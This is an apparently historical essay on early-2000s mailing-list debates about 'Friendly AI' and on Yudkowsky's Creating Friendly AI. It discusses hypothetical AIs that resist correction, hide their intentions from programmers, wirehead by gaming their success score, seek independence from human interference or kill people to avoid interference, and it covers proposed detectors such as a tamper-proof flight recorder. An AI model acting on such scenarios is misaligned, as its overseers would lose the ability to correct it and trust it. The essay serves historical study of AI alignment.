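When members congratulated Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, presumably on the institute, a poster called Zero Powers wrote that they could see why people would want an AI to be friendly, but not why the AI would want to be. Another member had compared humans to ants. Zero Powers imagined being a great mind that such creatures had made, and thought it would probably feel exploited if they asked for help with their "puny, little problems" when it could be out exploring. Zero Powers did not expect the AI to be malignant, only to have no interest in people.

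On 5 September Brent Allsop answered that greater minds would go on caring about lesser ones. If dogs had created us, he argued, we would want to know what smells are like for them, and in return we would help them to see colour. He also thought that a growing civilisation could spend a smaller share of its effort on ants and still do more for them, since 0.1 per cent of a billion is far more than 1 per cent of ten. The arithmetic is right, but the ants benefit only if the share never falls to zero and the effort is well meant, and people pave over ants' nests as well as studying them. Allsop also assumed that a greater mind would enjoy new sensations and like to share them, which is what Zero Powers had asked him to explain.

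Samantha Atkins, who was not one of the institute's founders, offered the same answer as a hope. She suggested that compassion between species might make good logical sense and that a very intelligent mind might naturally arrive at it, but she admitted that nobody had worked out why it should. She had already tried two other reasons and replied "Go tell it to the chimps" to each: that humans are conscious, and that they created the AI.

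A member who signed as "xgl" drew a less comfortable conclusion from Yudkowsky's older writings. xgl argued that a mind of the kind Yudkowsky had described, if it acted at all, would act because the action was objectively right, not because it felt grateful. So even if such a mind was the best alternative for humanity, xgl would approach it "with fear and trembling". Yudkowsky had held the same position in 1998, based on his argument about objective morality, but it frightened xgl more than it had frightened him.

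### What people could offer in exchange

Lorrey, who had suggested two years earlier that an AI should follow its rational self-interest, now described how that self-interest might protect people. A new AI would realise that it owed its existence to its makers and still needed their help. It would learn how markets work and solve human problems to earn more processing power and freedom. If one turned out to be a psychopath, a proper system of oversight would put it down.

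Yudkowsky attacked nearly every step of Lorrey's argument. He said Lorrey had assumed that the AI would want independence without explaining how it got that desire. He also argued that only a more intelligent overseer could oversee the AI, and that nobody could put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet", so people had to make such decisions before the AI became superintelligent.

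J. R. Molloy, another regular, proposed that people keep AIs happy and let them know whom to thank for it. When Leitl objected, Molloy replied that clever poor people work for rich stupid ones all the time. Leitl answered, "Do you work for rabbits? For daisies?" He asked what people could give a superhuman AI that it could not get for itself.

Leitl thought the only thing an AI could gain from people was the atoms in their bodies, and that it could take what they owned. Economists have a partial answer, which is that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the better one saves time by leaving some of the work to the other. But this assumes that the stronger party cannot take what the weaker one owns. Samantha Atkins replied to Leitl that people would be useful for quite some time, since they knew how to run real societies and the machines would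 need experience to learn it. That is a sensible reason to expect cooperation at first, but it gives people no protection once the machines have learned.

### Goals as something designers put there

Yudkowsky thought that most of the people in the thread were describing themselves. He told Zero Powers that anyone who imagines resenting the ants is an evolved human, with inherited instincts for spotting cheats and avoiding exploitation, and that a designed mind need not have any of these. By then it seemed to him "the default scenario" that all ultimate goals are arbitrary, in which case a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do" (Yudkowsky, 5 September).

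Zero Powers used Yudkowsky's point against him, arguing that friendship and returning favours are evolved human habits too. Powers asked why an AI should then respond to friendly treatment, and whether anyone could teach it about friendship without also teaching it about enmity. Yudkowsky said that he didn't expect an AI to respond that way. He argued that programmers had to be friendly because an adversary would be tempted to lie to the AI, and a mind built partly on lies would not hold together. He conceded that he was not being clear and did not have time to be.

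Jon Reeves, who usually read the list without posting, asked why an AI would want to be unfriendly, when killing or enslaving several billion people would take so much effort. Yudkowsky answered that it would have no motive to be unfriendly. The danger was that it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and "use us for spare parts". Reeves had also suggested that thinking beings value diversity. Yudkowsky asked how that value would get into an arbitrary piece of source code, and wrote that friendliness would be in the AI because "the programming team put it there".

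In 1998 he had called Bostrom's proposal to build moral drives into a superintelligence exactly the wrong answer. Two years later he was defending a position much closer to Bostrom's, against people who found it naive.

### Supergoals and subgoals

Jason Joel Thompson suggested that a superior intelligence would detect whatever limited it and find a way around it. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing supergoals, which a system pursues for their own sake, with subgoals, which it pursues only as a means to supergoals. He argued that past a certain level of intelligence, designers can still tell an AI what to do, but no longer how to do it.

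Suppose a system gives its supergoal the value *V*, and a step changes the chance of achieving it from *p* to *q* without affecting anything else the system cares about. The step is then worth (*q* − *p*) × *V*. If a machine exists to keep people healthy, and a second power supply raises its chance of doing so from 60 to 90 per cent, the power supply is worth 0.3*V*. If the supply doesn't change that chance, it is worth nothing. If running it would poison people, *q* is lower than *p*, so the machine has a reason to switch it off.

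Yudkowsky insisted on the distinction because he thought that without it people relied on goals they had not explained. In June 2001 he described a fallacy he kept hearing, in which someone shows that X is a means to Y and concludes that everyone must do X, without showing that Y is desirable. Arguments about what an AI "would want" often had the same gap. Thompson's AI, for example, removes limits on its own effectiveness, but a limit matters only if the system has a goal. If that goal is to help people, the AI would be removing limits on its ability to help them.

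The distinction does not remove every worry. Almost any supergoal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so one can predict that an AI will seek both, even without knowing its supergoal. Yudkowsky accepted this on 14 September, in a related thread. He wrote that an AI whose goal was to be friendly would invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference. It would do this without harming the humans, he argued, because harming them would mean a subgoal "stomping on" a supergoal. This may not have reassured people who had hoped to keep the ability to shut an AI down.

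He used the same phrase in October about Marvin Minsky, who had attended his talk on friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering. Minsky had said, roughly, that an AI asked to settle the Goldbach conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this showed Minsky had "not gotten very far", and in effect wrote him off unless something new came up. His criticism is correct for an AI whose supergoal is friendliness and which works on the conjecture because somebody asked it to. But if settling the conjecture is itself the supergoal, killing everyone conflicts with no higher goal, and the formula gives it a positive value whenever people are likely to interfere. Minsky's example then illustrates well why the choice of supergoal matters so much.

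A message of 1 October, whose author's name is missing from the archive, went further than Yudkowsky had, moving the discussion from whether designers can choose an AI's goal to whether they can write it down. Its writer argued that subgoals are only a shortcut for minds too limited to consider their final aim directly, so what matters is how the AI ranks possible states of the world. "Make people happy" is far too vague for that. Programmers would need a procedure that rates how desirable any state of the world is. The procedure could have several parts, such as maximizing one thing while keeping another above a minimum, but it would have to produce a single ranking, or the AI would contradict itself.

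Few others took up the distinction. On 24 September Yudkowsky complained that he had been explaining it for weeks to no effect and that people were "just playing with words". Samantha Atkins told him that the leader of such a project had to learn to win people over. He answered that the project needed only a small number of people, most of whom would understand at once. He added that a more cynical person might think talking to anyone else just made it more likely that somebody would shut the project down. He expected it to cost less than a large company had spent on preparing its computers for the year 2000, but wrote within the hour that he could be "big-time wrong" about this. In February 2002 he complained that people were still asking the questions they had asked in 1999. Leitl replied that most people outside their circle had not heard of Friendly AI, and that he considered friendliness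 "a mythical property". Yudkowsky said that he knew this, but would have expected people to find it useful by then to separate supergoals from subgoals, whatever they believed about the outcome.

### Whether any safeguard could last

A member could accept that designers choose an AI's first goals and still doubt that those goals would last. Zero Powers asked how anyone would keep friendliness as an AI's goal once the AI began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied that if there is no objective morality, those questions have no answers, and the AI has no reason to drop the goals it was given. If there is one, he wrote, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway."

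On 9 September Zero Powers replied that this was pretty much a concession that there was little assurance of a human-friendly AI. The reply was justified, because Yudkowsky's argument for friendliness covered only a world without an objective morality. If there was one, people still had to hope that the right answer was good for them.

Samantha Atkins raised a broader doubt, writing that nobody can program humans to be always friendly, so the chance of doing it with truly smart robots was even smaller. Molloy told her to calm down, since "We won't know until we try". Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Bostrom in 1998. Molloy also suggested letting only the friendliest AIs become the parents of the next generation, as breeders do with animals.

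Leitl thought that this missed how the transition would happen. He expected one AI to start improving itself, pull ahead and wipe out its competitors, and only then branch into many kinds. Breeding a hundred friendly machines would not help unless that one stayed friendly. He also believed that whatever made an AI powerful made it less friendly. He based his forecasts on two assumptions, that computing has physical limits and that evolution will persist. He thought that when imperfect copies compete for limited resources, the kinder ones lose.

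Leitl's two claims apply to different periods. Competition can erode a machine's goals only if it has competitors, and by his own account the first AI would have none until it branched. A first AI with the right goals might prevent that competition, as Yudkowsky more or less hoped. Leitl gave no reason why it couldn't, though Yudkowsky hadn't shown that anyone could build such an AI.

Leitl concluded that people should regulate the research. He would treat programs that evolve their own machine code as dangerous, confine the work to permanently offline buildings that data could enter but not leave, and have old hard drives destroyed on the spot with thermite. He was not sure that these measures would do any good, but he thought they would buy time. If somebody defied a moratorium and was about to succeed before the world was ready, he would "nuke him without a second thought". Leitl said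 that if he had to choose between "technophobic" and "suicidal", he would take technophobic every time. His controls were at least as strict as anything Joy had sketched at Stanford, and he was a regular on the same list where John had complained about Luddites six months earlier.

Samantha Atkins did not accept his premises, but she wrote on 2 October that if an AI had no use for people except as raw material, every human being should work to make sure that nobody ever built one. She found it odd that list members could describe such a future, cheer it on, and then wonder why there were technophobes. She preferred to act as if the singularity would be slow, since that might give people a little more control over it.

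Leitl also objected to the word "friendly". People disagree about what is friendly, as parents and children do about whether a prohibition is, so he asked Yudkowsky to call his goal "Eliezer-Friendly". Andrew Lias had wondered the day before whether people would recognise a friendly AI's behaviour as friendly. Nobody in the thread answered either of them well.

### Harder questions, and who was asking them

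At the end of September Yudkowsky tried to show the list what he would regard as useful problems. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, set two and a bonus:

- An AI learns a great deal about its subgoals, such as playing chess well, and almost nothing new about friendliness, because friendliness rarely affects the next move. Might later versions come to give priority to the subgoals, where nearly all the learning is?
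- The programmers have made a mistake in the goals, or have changed their minds. How do they get the AI to let them correct it, when a change of goals would interfere with whatever it now wants?
- Suppose the AI not only resists the correction but realises that it must do so secretly. How could anyone tell?

He asked for features of the whole design and ruled out patches for single cases. Three weeks earlier he had told Lorrey that one does not do research in this area, one "gets it right the first time". But he had added that a well-designed AI would recover from its programmers' errors, and he was now asking how to make such recovery possible.

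Dan Fabulich answered within a few hours. He thought that overwriting friendliness was "a feature, not a bug", because the AI's true goal was the truth, and friendliness was only something people hoped it would keep in mind on the way. Yudkowsky had believed something very close to this in 1998. Fabulich was more cautious about the other two problems. He thought programmers could give the AI the goal of doing what they asked, even if they changed their minds. They might catch a primitive AI deceiving them by inspecting its workings, but he thought this would soon become infeasible, and then they could only watch it and ask it questions.

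In October list members discussed whether anyone else was working on such things. Someone had argued that a ten-dollar donation to the Extropy Institute would save as many as six lives if the institute brought the singularity four days nearer, and had asked whether the Red Cross could match that. Samantha Atkins hoped this was a joke. She was not at all sure that reaching the singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them.

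Brian Atkins named three people who were thinking about friendly AI, or might soon be: Yudkowsky, Minsky and Ben Goertzel, whose company was building an AI system called Webmind. Goertzel expected an AI to become more intelligent slowly, within an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least to persuade him to design for a sudden takeoff anyway. This fallback was reasonable because precautions that suffice for a sudden takeoff should also suffice for a gradual one, but not vice versa.

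Broderick doubted that mainstream AI researchers would care about the idea. He thought they would find it premature, as if the designers of a horse and buggy had worried about a windshield that could survive the sound barrier, though he added that this was not his own view. The comparison reminded Yudkowsky of an old objection to gray goo, that a nanomachine could no more escape into nature than a car could go wild and live off tree sap. He had responded to that objection by saying he would start worrying when cars learned to reproduce. He answered Broderick in the same way, writing "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..."

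The joke is good and makes a fair point about the comparison, because nobody expects a buggy to redesign itself. But Broderick had predicted what researchers would think, and he was right about that for some time. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009.

### "Somewhat cavalier"

On 6 November 2000, in a thread about AI safeguards, Yudkowsky told a member called Spike that he had once been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mainly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He said he had since got over this and could now put everything strictly in terms of cause and effect. He was writing the missing section on Friendly AI, which grew into the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* the following year.

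Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes how the doubt started. In it, his earlier self, "Eliezer2000", still thinks he has proved that building a superintelligence is right if anything is, which seems to imply that nobody can legitimately object to the project. Then he wonders whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. One reply is that respecting this preference would not be right in a meaningless world either. But people who had it would still have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and that conflict would hinder his project even if life did have meaning.

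Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably prefer to live in either case. He felt that people who help out of altruism should not come to regret it. So he began to work out which fallback goals to give an AI, in case superintelligences did not find their own by pure logic. He saw this as a small repair to a theory he otherwise considered perfect.

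The messages from 2000 support the central part of this account. On 14 September he wrote that he now believed, unlike two years before, that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". The memoir describes the same fallback, and he had described the same two cases to Zero Powers on 6 September. The memoir and the November message also agree that he made progress when he stopped relying on a mysterious rightness and asked what one could build into a machine.

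The motive comes from the memoir. None of these messages mentions what a funder would want, though Yudkowsky had little reason to discuss a donor's death in public. If the story is accurate and Atkins began paying at about the time of the founding, Yudkowsky's doubt arose between 27 July and 6 September. That was before most of the September thread, which suggests that the list did not cause it. The list may still have hurried him, since he opened his message of 14 September by saying he was now convinced that he had to write a page on Friendly AI. In December 2004 he said he would have been just as wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences if the Extropians had not kept pressing him about it.

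The two accounts differ most over how much he understood in November 2000. He wrote at the time as if he had already corrected his error, but in 2008 he said that he had only begun to understand it then, and that the rest came slowly over the following years. The September messages support the 2008 account, because in them he was still telling Zero Powers that an objective morality, if one existed, would override whatever the programmers had asked for.

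## Creating Friendly AI, 2001, and the replies to it

In September 2000 Yudkowsky put aside "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he thought would be a small companion paper on Friendly AI. It took him eight months. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropians on 18 April that the companion had reached 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the design text, which was 360. He was circulating it for comment before the official launch, and asked readers to check an index of common questions before writing to him. SIAI launched version 1.0, as *Creating Friendly AI*, on 15 June.

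The institute printed praise from two readers at the front of Creating Friendly AI. Drexler wrote that it had begun to fill one of the largest blanks in the picture of humanity's future, and Ben Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Goertzel's praise is more interesting because he had spent part of January disputing an early draft.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be Friendly from the moment it could make real-world plans, and to remain Friendly however capable it became. He therefore ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid or believing something false. He also assumed that nobody could hold it by force, and in 2002 he tried to support this assumption with role-played tests of whether an AI could be confined.

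Yudkowsky split the work into three problems: getting the AI to decide a particular case correctly, making it able to learn what is Friendly, and making it *want* to learn. Most earlier discussion had been about the first. He thought the third was unique to Friendly AI, because programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes and the AI would have to help correct them.

For the first problem he offered only a working answer, "volition-based Friendliness". The AI should try to do what people ask, and should prevent pain, death and interference that they have not chosen. He rejected this definition in 2004 in favour of extrapolated volition, since what people ask for may differ from what they would want if they knew more. In the part on policy, the headings give his verdicts in advance. Regulation and relinquishment each have a minus sign and "selective support" has a plus. (He and the computer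 scientist Bill Hibbard would argue about regulation in 2003.)

### Why a designed mind would not hit back

Yudkowsky began with the habit that had annoyed him most in the threads of 2000, predicting an AI's motives by imagining oneself in its place. He asked readers to picture somebody punching a young AI in the nose. A human's adrenaline would rise and their fists would clench before they had any thought. The AI might conclude only that it had better not stand there next time. If it worked out that the punch was deliberate, it might ask whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often, or politely request that the attacker stop wanting to punch it.

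Punching back is much harder for an AI to invent than it looks. The AI would have to realise that the attacker meant to damage the AI itself, rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic. It would also have to see itself and the attacker as something like opponents in a game, and know that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back. Humans don't need this reasoning because evolution gave them the conclusion as an instinct, long before anything on Earth could have followed the argument. An AI that did reach the conclusion would treat retaliation as a subgoal and use it only when it helped.

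People kept telling Yudkowsky that the AI would then turn hitting people from a useful subgoal into an instinct, to save time. He replied that this would be a bad trade by the AI's current goals, because a fast computer would save perhaps 1 per cent of its reaction time, or 0.01 per cent, and would hit people even when this defeated its own purposes.

Yudkowsky also thought that selfishness was something evolution had added to minds. Natural selection works mostly on individuals, so evolved minds have goals that centre on themselves. He thought a designed mind would lack this self-interest entirely, so there would be none suppressed that could emerge later. Asked about its own welfare, a young Friendly AI would say, "The welfare of what?" It might look after its hardware, but only as a person looks after a useful computer.

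Yudkowsky also answered the list members who wanted to win an AI's friendship by treating it well. He pointed out that cooperation between rough equals serves almost any goal, including building a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminating humanity. But programmers would have to build in any loyalty that lasted after the AI no longer needed to cooperate, and he saw no reason why "be kind to people as long as they were kind to you" should be easier to build than "be kind to people".

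The argument is convincing about resentment and revenge, but an AI could be dangerous without either. In a footnote he described a traffic controller that treats congestion as bad in itself and might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad," rather than a fanatic.

### One goal at the top

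Yudkowsky proposed a design in which Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal and every other goal is a subgoal. A Friendly traffic controller, for example, would reduce congestion because people want to get where they are going. The value of a subgoal changes automatically when the AI revises its estimate of how much that subgoal serves Friendliness.

So the AI never has to weigh Friendliness against, say, improving itself. Self-improvement is valuable only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people. Yudkowsky warned programmers who wanted the AI to concentrate on self-improvement against the shortcut of making it a second supergoal. He advised them to work out why they wanted the AI to concentrate on it and give the AI that reason.

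If a young AI can't see the connection, the programmers tell it, for instance, that curiosity leads to discoveries, and it treats their statement as evidence until it has enough experience to judge for itself. It can also learn exceptions. An AI might be 98 per cent confident that doing what users ask is Friendly, and still discover that this isn't true of requests from Saddam Hussein.

This arrangement removes the conflict between goals that many list members had expected, but it depends heavily on the supergoal being right. A person with a mistaken principle often has other feelings that hinder them from acting on it, whereas an AI of this kind has nothing that could oppose a mistaken supergoal, because all its other goals come from it.

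### A goal that the AI might have wrong

The previous September, Yudkowsky had asked the list how programmers could correct an AI whose present goals gave it a reason to resist. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he traced this resistance to the AI's certainty about its goals. If an AI is sure of its three supergoals and its programmers want to remove one, it expects to achieve less of what it now wants if it lets them.

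Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. He compared this with the colour of the sky. An AI could easily change its stored entry for "sky" from blue to green, but that would not change the sky. He distinguished three ways an AI might represent its aim, which lead to very different behaviour.

| What the AI is trying to achieve | If it can edit its own goals | If programmers want to correct them |
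|---|---|---|
| Whatever is stored under "Friendliness" | It can store something easier | It has no reason to prefer the correction to the easier goal |
| A fixed description of Friendliness | It leaves the description alone | It resists |
| Something outside, which the description approximates | It changes the description only on evidence | It takes the correction as evidence |

An invented example shows how the last kind would work. Suppose an AI gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, that its present goal is right. Its programmers object. The AI believes they are twenty times more likely to object if the goal is wrong than if it is right, so it multiplies the odds against the goal by twenty. The odds that the goal is right become 9 to 20, a probability of 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The AI now has reason to accept the programmers' replacement, provided it thinks the replacement is more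 likely than that to be right.

Yudkowsky's own figures were more lopsided. His AI starts out 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to object nine times in ten if the action is unFriendly, but only once in 10,000 times if it is Friendly. After a single objection, its confidence falls to 0.1 per cent. If the programmers say nothing, its confidence rises to about 95 per cent, because they are more likely to object to an unFriendly action.

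The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to people who could correct it. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description doesn't affect most decisions, because it lowers every option's chance of being Friendly equally, but it matters when one option is to silence the people who could correct the AI.

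He knew that a careless version of this would fail, and wrote four short dialogues to show how. In the first, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it sets about turning the universe into copies of him. It rejects his correction because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. The second AI decides that its real goal must be his satisfaction, and offers to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied. The third understands that his words matter only as evidence of what he would sanely want, and it stops at once, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth reasons that a ten-second delay would do less harm than transforming the Midwest by mistake, so it asks him before acting.

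The second dialogue is the important one. An AI that treats the programmers' approval as its goal, rather than as evidence about its goal, will pursue that approval by the quickest means available, even if its goals are called "probable".

### Why the objection should count

The invented example depends on the number twenty. If the AI thought the programmers were equally likely to object whether its goal was right or wrong, their objections would leave the odds at 9 to 1. A young AI believes that the objections are informative because the programmers told it so.

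Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, but thought it harmless as long as what the programmers said was true, since the AI could check. If they claim 99 per cent confidence in each of a hundred statements and five turn out to be false, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as 95 per cent. He therefore forbade programmers to exaggerate for safety's sake. If an AI ignores their honest alarm, inflating a number will not make it take them more seriously.

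Checking works well for claims about curiosity or computer memory, but less well for claims about what is good. An AI that wrongly believes a stove is cool will find out when it touches the stove, but one that is wrong about Friendliness may find out only if somebody tells it. It has to infer that people who are reliable about facts are also reliable about values. That inference may be reasonable, but testing their factual claims cannot establish it.

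The programmers also cannot talk the AI into trusting them completely. If it reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2 per cent chance that they are thoroughly self-deceived, its confidence in anything it has only their word for cannot exceed 99.8 per cent. Their assurances cannot raise the limit, because self-deceived people would give the same assurances. A deliberate lie would do far more damage than many honest mistakes, since people who lied about one thing might also have lied about the methods for detecting lies. The AI could end up doubting nearly everything it had learned from them, which Yudkowsky called a "philosophical crisis".

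The design also assumes that the AI still has some doubt about its goal. If an AI starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that its goal is right, the same objection, twenty times likelier if the goal is wrong, lowers those odds to 500 to 1, and the AI is still 99.8 per cent sure that its programmers are mistaken. Yudkowsky wanted a mature AI to be capable of this, because he hoped it would do the right thing even if every programmer had the wrong idea. But an AI that had become confident in a wrong goal would behave the same way, and the arithmetic doesn't ensure that an AI will stay doubtful until its mistakes are corrected.

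### Errors in its own origins

Yudkowsky's answer was to have the AI look for the causes of the programmers' statements. He described a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles per hour. If an accident stops them before they mention vehicle 4,145, the AI can still make a good guess about its speed, because thousands of identical instructions probably have a common cause. The AI could also guess moral judgements the programmers hadn't stated, by learning what leads people to make such judgements. He called these causes "shapers". An AI that understood them could notice when a programmer's judgement came from something the programmer would disown, such as a factual mistake or a bias in their own favour.

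He then applied the idea to the AI itself, under the name "causal validity". A chain of causes runs from the programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to the AI's code. If a programmer means to type "friendly" but types "frqendly", the sensible response is to correct the typo and carry on, unless "frqendly" is somehow better. He wanted the AI to treat faults in its own design the same way, whether they came from a typing error, a memory bit flipped by radiation, or a theory that did not work as its inventors had pictured. If the programmers came to think that *Creating Friendly AI* was wrong from the start, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself as they ought to have written it.

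The rule behind this is that "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Yudkowsky saw that the rule, followed all the way back, leaves nothing valid, because the programmers' purposes come from human evolution, evolution began with chemicals, and chemicals have no valid purposes to pass on. He answered that a rule that abolishes every value also abolishes the reason for following it, though he admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

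A more practical difficulty, much nearer the end of the chain, is that the AI has to know which causes are errors. A flipped bit is easy to identify as one. But natural selection gave people both their partiality to their own children and their tendency to overrate themselves, so an AI can't decide to keep one and discard the other just by tracing them to their source. It also needs a standard, which must come from the same people whose judgement it is checking.

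In the same passage he recalled spending "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He explained in a footnote that he stopped after realising that even if somebody discovered an objective morality, an AI might need people to supply some of the content before it could find it. Once he was thinking about what to supply, he could face the possibility that there was no such morality and work out what would still be worth wanting. The footnote fits the fallback goals in his 2008 memoir, but does not mention a donor who would rather stay alive. He wrote it much closer to the events, so it deserves at least as much weight as the memoir. He still wrote that the probability of an objective morality was not zero.

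### Injunctions

Yudkowsky proposed injunctions for dangers that might arise before the AI could understand them. An injunction is a rule that the AI follows even when its reasoning about the particular case points the other way. People do this when they always leave for the airport half an hour early. They usually waste the half hour, but occasionally it saves them the price of a ticket, and they can't tell in advance which trips will need it.

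He did not think that an injunction could restrain an AI as a vow restrains a dieter. An absolute rule helps a dieter resist the temptation of a cookie, but an AI does not want the cookie, so a rule "just there to tell" it about the calories gains nothing from being absolute or from having other rules added to it.

An *ethical* injunction has no exceptions, because the AI is likelier to be wrong than right when it thinks it has found one. His example was that the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. If a young AI concludes that they would panic on learning what it is thinking, they would probably be right to panic. (His definition compares only how often the AI would break the rule rightly and wrongly. The costs matter too. One disastrous exception could outweigh many harmless ones.)

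This creates a puzzle that he did not fully solve. He could imagine cases where a far more intelligent AI ought to conceal something, so the AI must be able to outgrow the rule. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably gone wrong. One approach was to give the AI a rule with no provision for outgrowing it, let it become superintelligent and see what happened, but he was hoping for something less "seat of the pants".

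As a backup he described a "flight recorder". The AI would run on fully deterministic hardware, and a tamper-proof device would log every input and its exact timing, so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI that meant to deceive its makers would have to form that intention, however briefly, and then hide it from every analysis tool people might ever invent. This is a clever answer to his question of how anybody could detect an AI that was secretly resisting. But checking the AI's whole life would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began, and he did not expect SIAI to be able to afford a flight recorder at the start. The less expensive alternative was a readable log summarising the AI's thoughts, which would work only if the intention to deceive appeared in the log before the AI could act on it.

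### Wireheading

Wireheading takes its name from the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. A system wireheads when it satisfies its measure of success instead of achieving the thing measured. Lenat had seen this in Eurisko, which gave each of its rules a score for usefulness. One new rule quickly got almost the highest score possible, and he could not at first understand what it was doing so well. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat eventually put part of the code where the rest of the program could not alter it. (Another rule declared that all rules invented by the machine were terrible and should go. Eurisko deleted that one among the first.)

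Yudkowsky called this the oldest problem in Friendly AI. He thought sealing off the goals would be enough for a primitive system, but not for one that was supposed to redesign itself, so he relied on the AI's foresight instead. An AI that considers tampering with its own success counter will predict the resulting future and judge it by what it wants *now*. If it wants people to be well, it will foresee an enormous counter and nobody looking after them, and so have reason not to tamper. Until the AI could make such predictions reliably, Yudkowsky thought, it should treat any change that affected its goal system as dangerous and avoid making it.

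He also ridiculed the claim that every mind must end up wanting the indicator of success instead of success itself. By that logic, he argued, an indicator of the indicator should then replace the first indicator, and so on without end.

That shows that wireheading is not inevitable. Whether an AI does it depends on whether it actually wants something outside its own score, as in the last row of the table above. Eurisko's rules had no such goal. They were judged only by their scores, and by that test the rule that stole credit was an excellent solution. The argument from foresight therefore applies only to an AI whose builders have already made it want something outside its score, which is the hard part, and the builders cannot use the argument to tell whether they have succeeded.

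### Goertzel's attractor

Goertzel had made his objections before he saw most of this machinery. The draft he read in January contained the argument about human motives and only a summary of the rest. On 24 January somebody asked him whether his AI might lose interest in humans. Goertzel (2001), in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, his online diary, answered, "Well, sure. Potentially. I sometimes lose interest in humans." He did not think this meant the end of the human race, since the arrival of humans had not been the end of the other primates. What he valued most in people was intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and he believed these would carry on in minds that were not human. This was not far from what Yudkowsky himself had written in 1998. (The comparison with primates is not very comforting. People have endangered every other species of great ape, mostly without meaning to.)

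Four days later Goertzel wrote to Yudkowsky directly. He accepted that AIs would probably be much saner than humans, without the jealousy and aggression, but thought that indifference to people might be an "attractor", a state that a changing system tends to settle into wherever it starts. Yudkowsky asked what forces would create it, and guessed that Goertzel was imagining a war of all against all in which kind AIs died out. Goertzel replied that he had something milder in mind. He expected most AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers. The AIs would want to learn things and do well in their own society, and friendliness to humans might still be on their list of goals, as "number 5,347".

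His second point was that computing power is limited, so AIs would compete for it even if they weren't hostile to each other. Two AIs might both want to create as much knowledge as possible but disagree about how. Yudkowsky replied that evolution needs imperfect copying, and asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, or let its Friendliness change in the copies. Goertzel had a good answer to the first question. An AI that thinks of an improvement, and cannot predict all its effects, might sensibly make a modified clone and test it. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by mutation and selection, the starting point had hardly mattered after a while. He expected the first AIs that could reproduce without help to care about keeping their offspring Friendly, but doubted that this would still be true of "the 99'th generation after that".

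Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they pictured the AI differently. Goertzel took Friendliness to be one goal among many, whose weight could drift down as the others grew. In Yudkowsky's design the other goals have no weight of their own, so an AI would never decide to care less about people in order to learn more. But a goal can also change without anyone deciding that it should. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing its Friendliness on intact, and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that it survives 99 generations is 37 per cent. If the chance for each generation is 99.99 per cent, the chance of survival is 99 per cent. Neither man had a figure for the chance per generation, and whether Friendliness would last depends almost entirely on that figure and on whether the AIs can catch their own errors.

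In the June version Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He wrote that blind evolution would always eventually wear away whatever the tests did not reward. Breeding AIs for skill at chess, for example, would produce minds that wanted to win at chess, whatever they had wanted originally. But he wrote that a community of Friendly AIs should be able to "smash evolution flat", because they would be watching the process. They could check every modified copy twice, first with a tenth of their available capacity and then with all of it, and stop the whole process as unsafe if the second check ever found something the first had missed. They could also keep copies of the original AI for comparison.

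The double check is a sensible precaution against faults that are hard to see, but it can't catch faults that neither check can recognise. Comparison with the original AI is a better safeguard against such faults, as long as later generations still give weight to what the original would have thought.

### How fast, and among whom

This grew out of the disagreement of the previous autumn, when Goertzel had expected AI to grow slowly inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but his case did not depend on persuading anyone of that. He argued that a cautious forecaster and a cautious engineer should assume opposite things. For a toll bridge, the forecaster estimating income assumes that half the expected traffic will come, while the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks.

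| Cautious assumption in a forecast | Cautious assumption when designing a Friendly AI |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement is slow and needs human help | It is rapid, and the AI directs it |
| The AI takes months or years to surpass people | It takes hours or weeks |
| The AI has to cooperate within the world economy | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Someone can switch off the first version if it goes wrong | The first version must contain no error that people can't undo |

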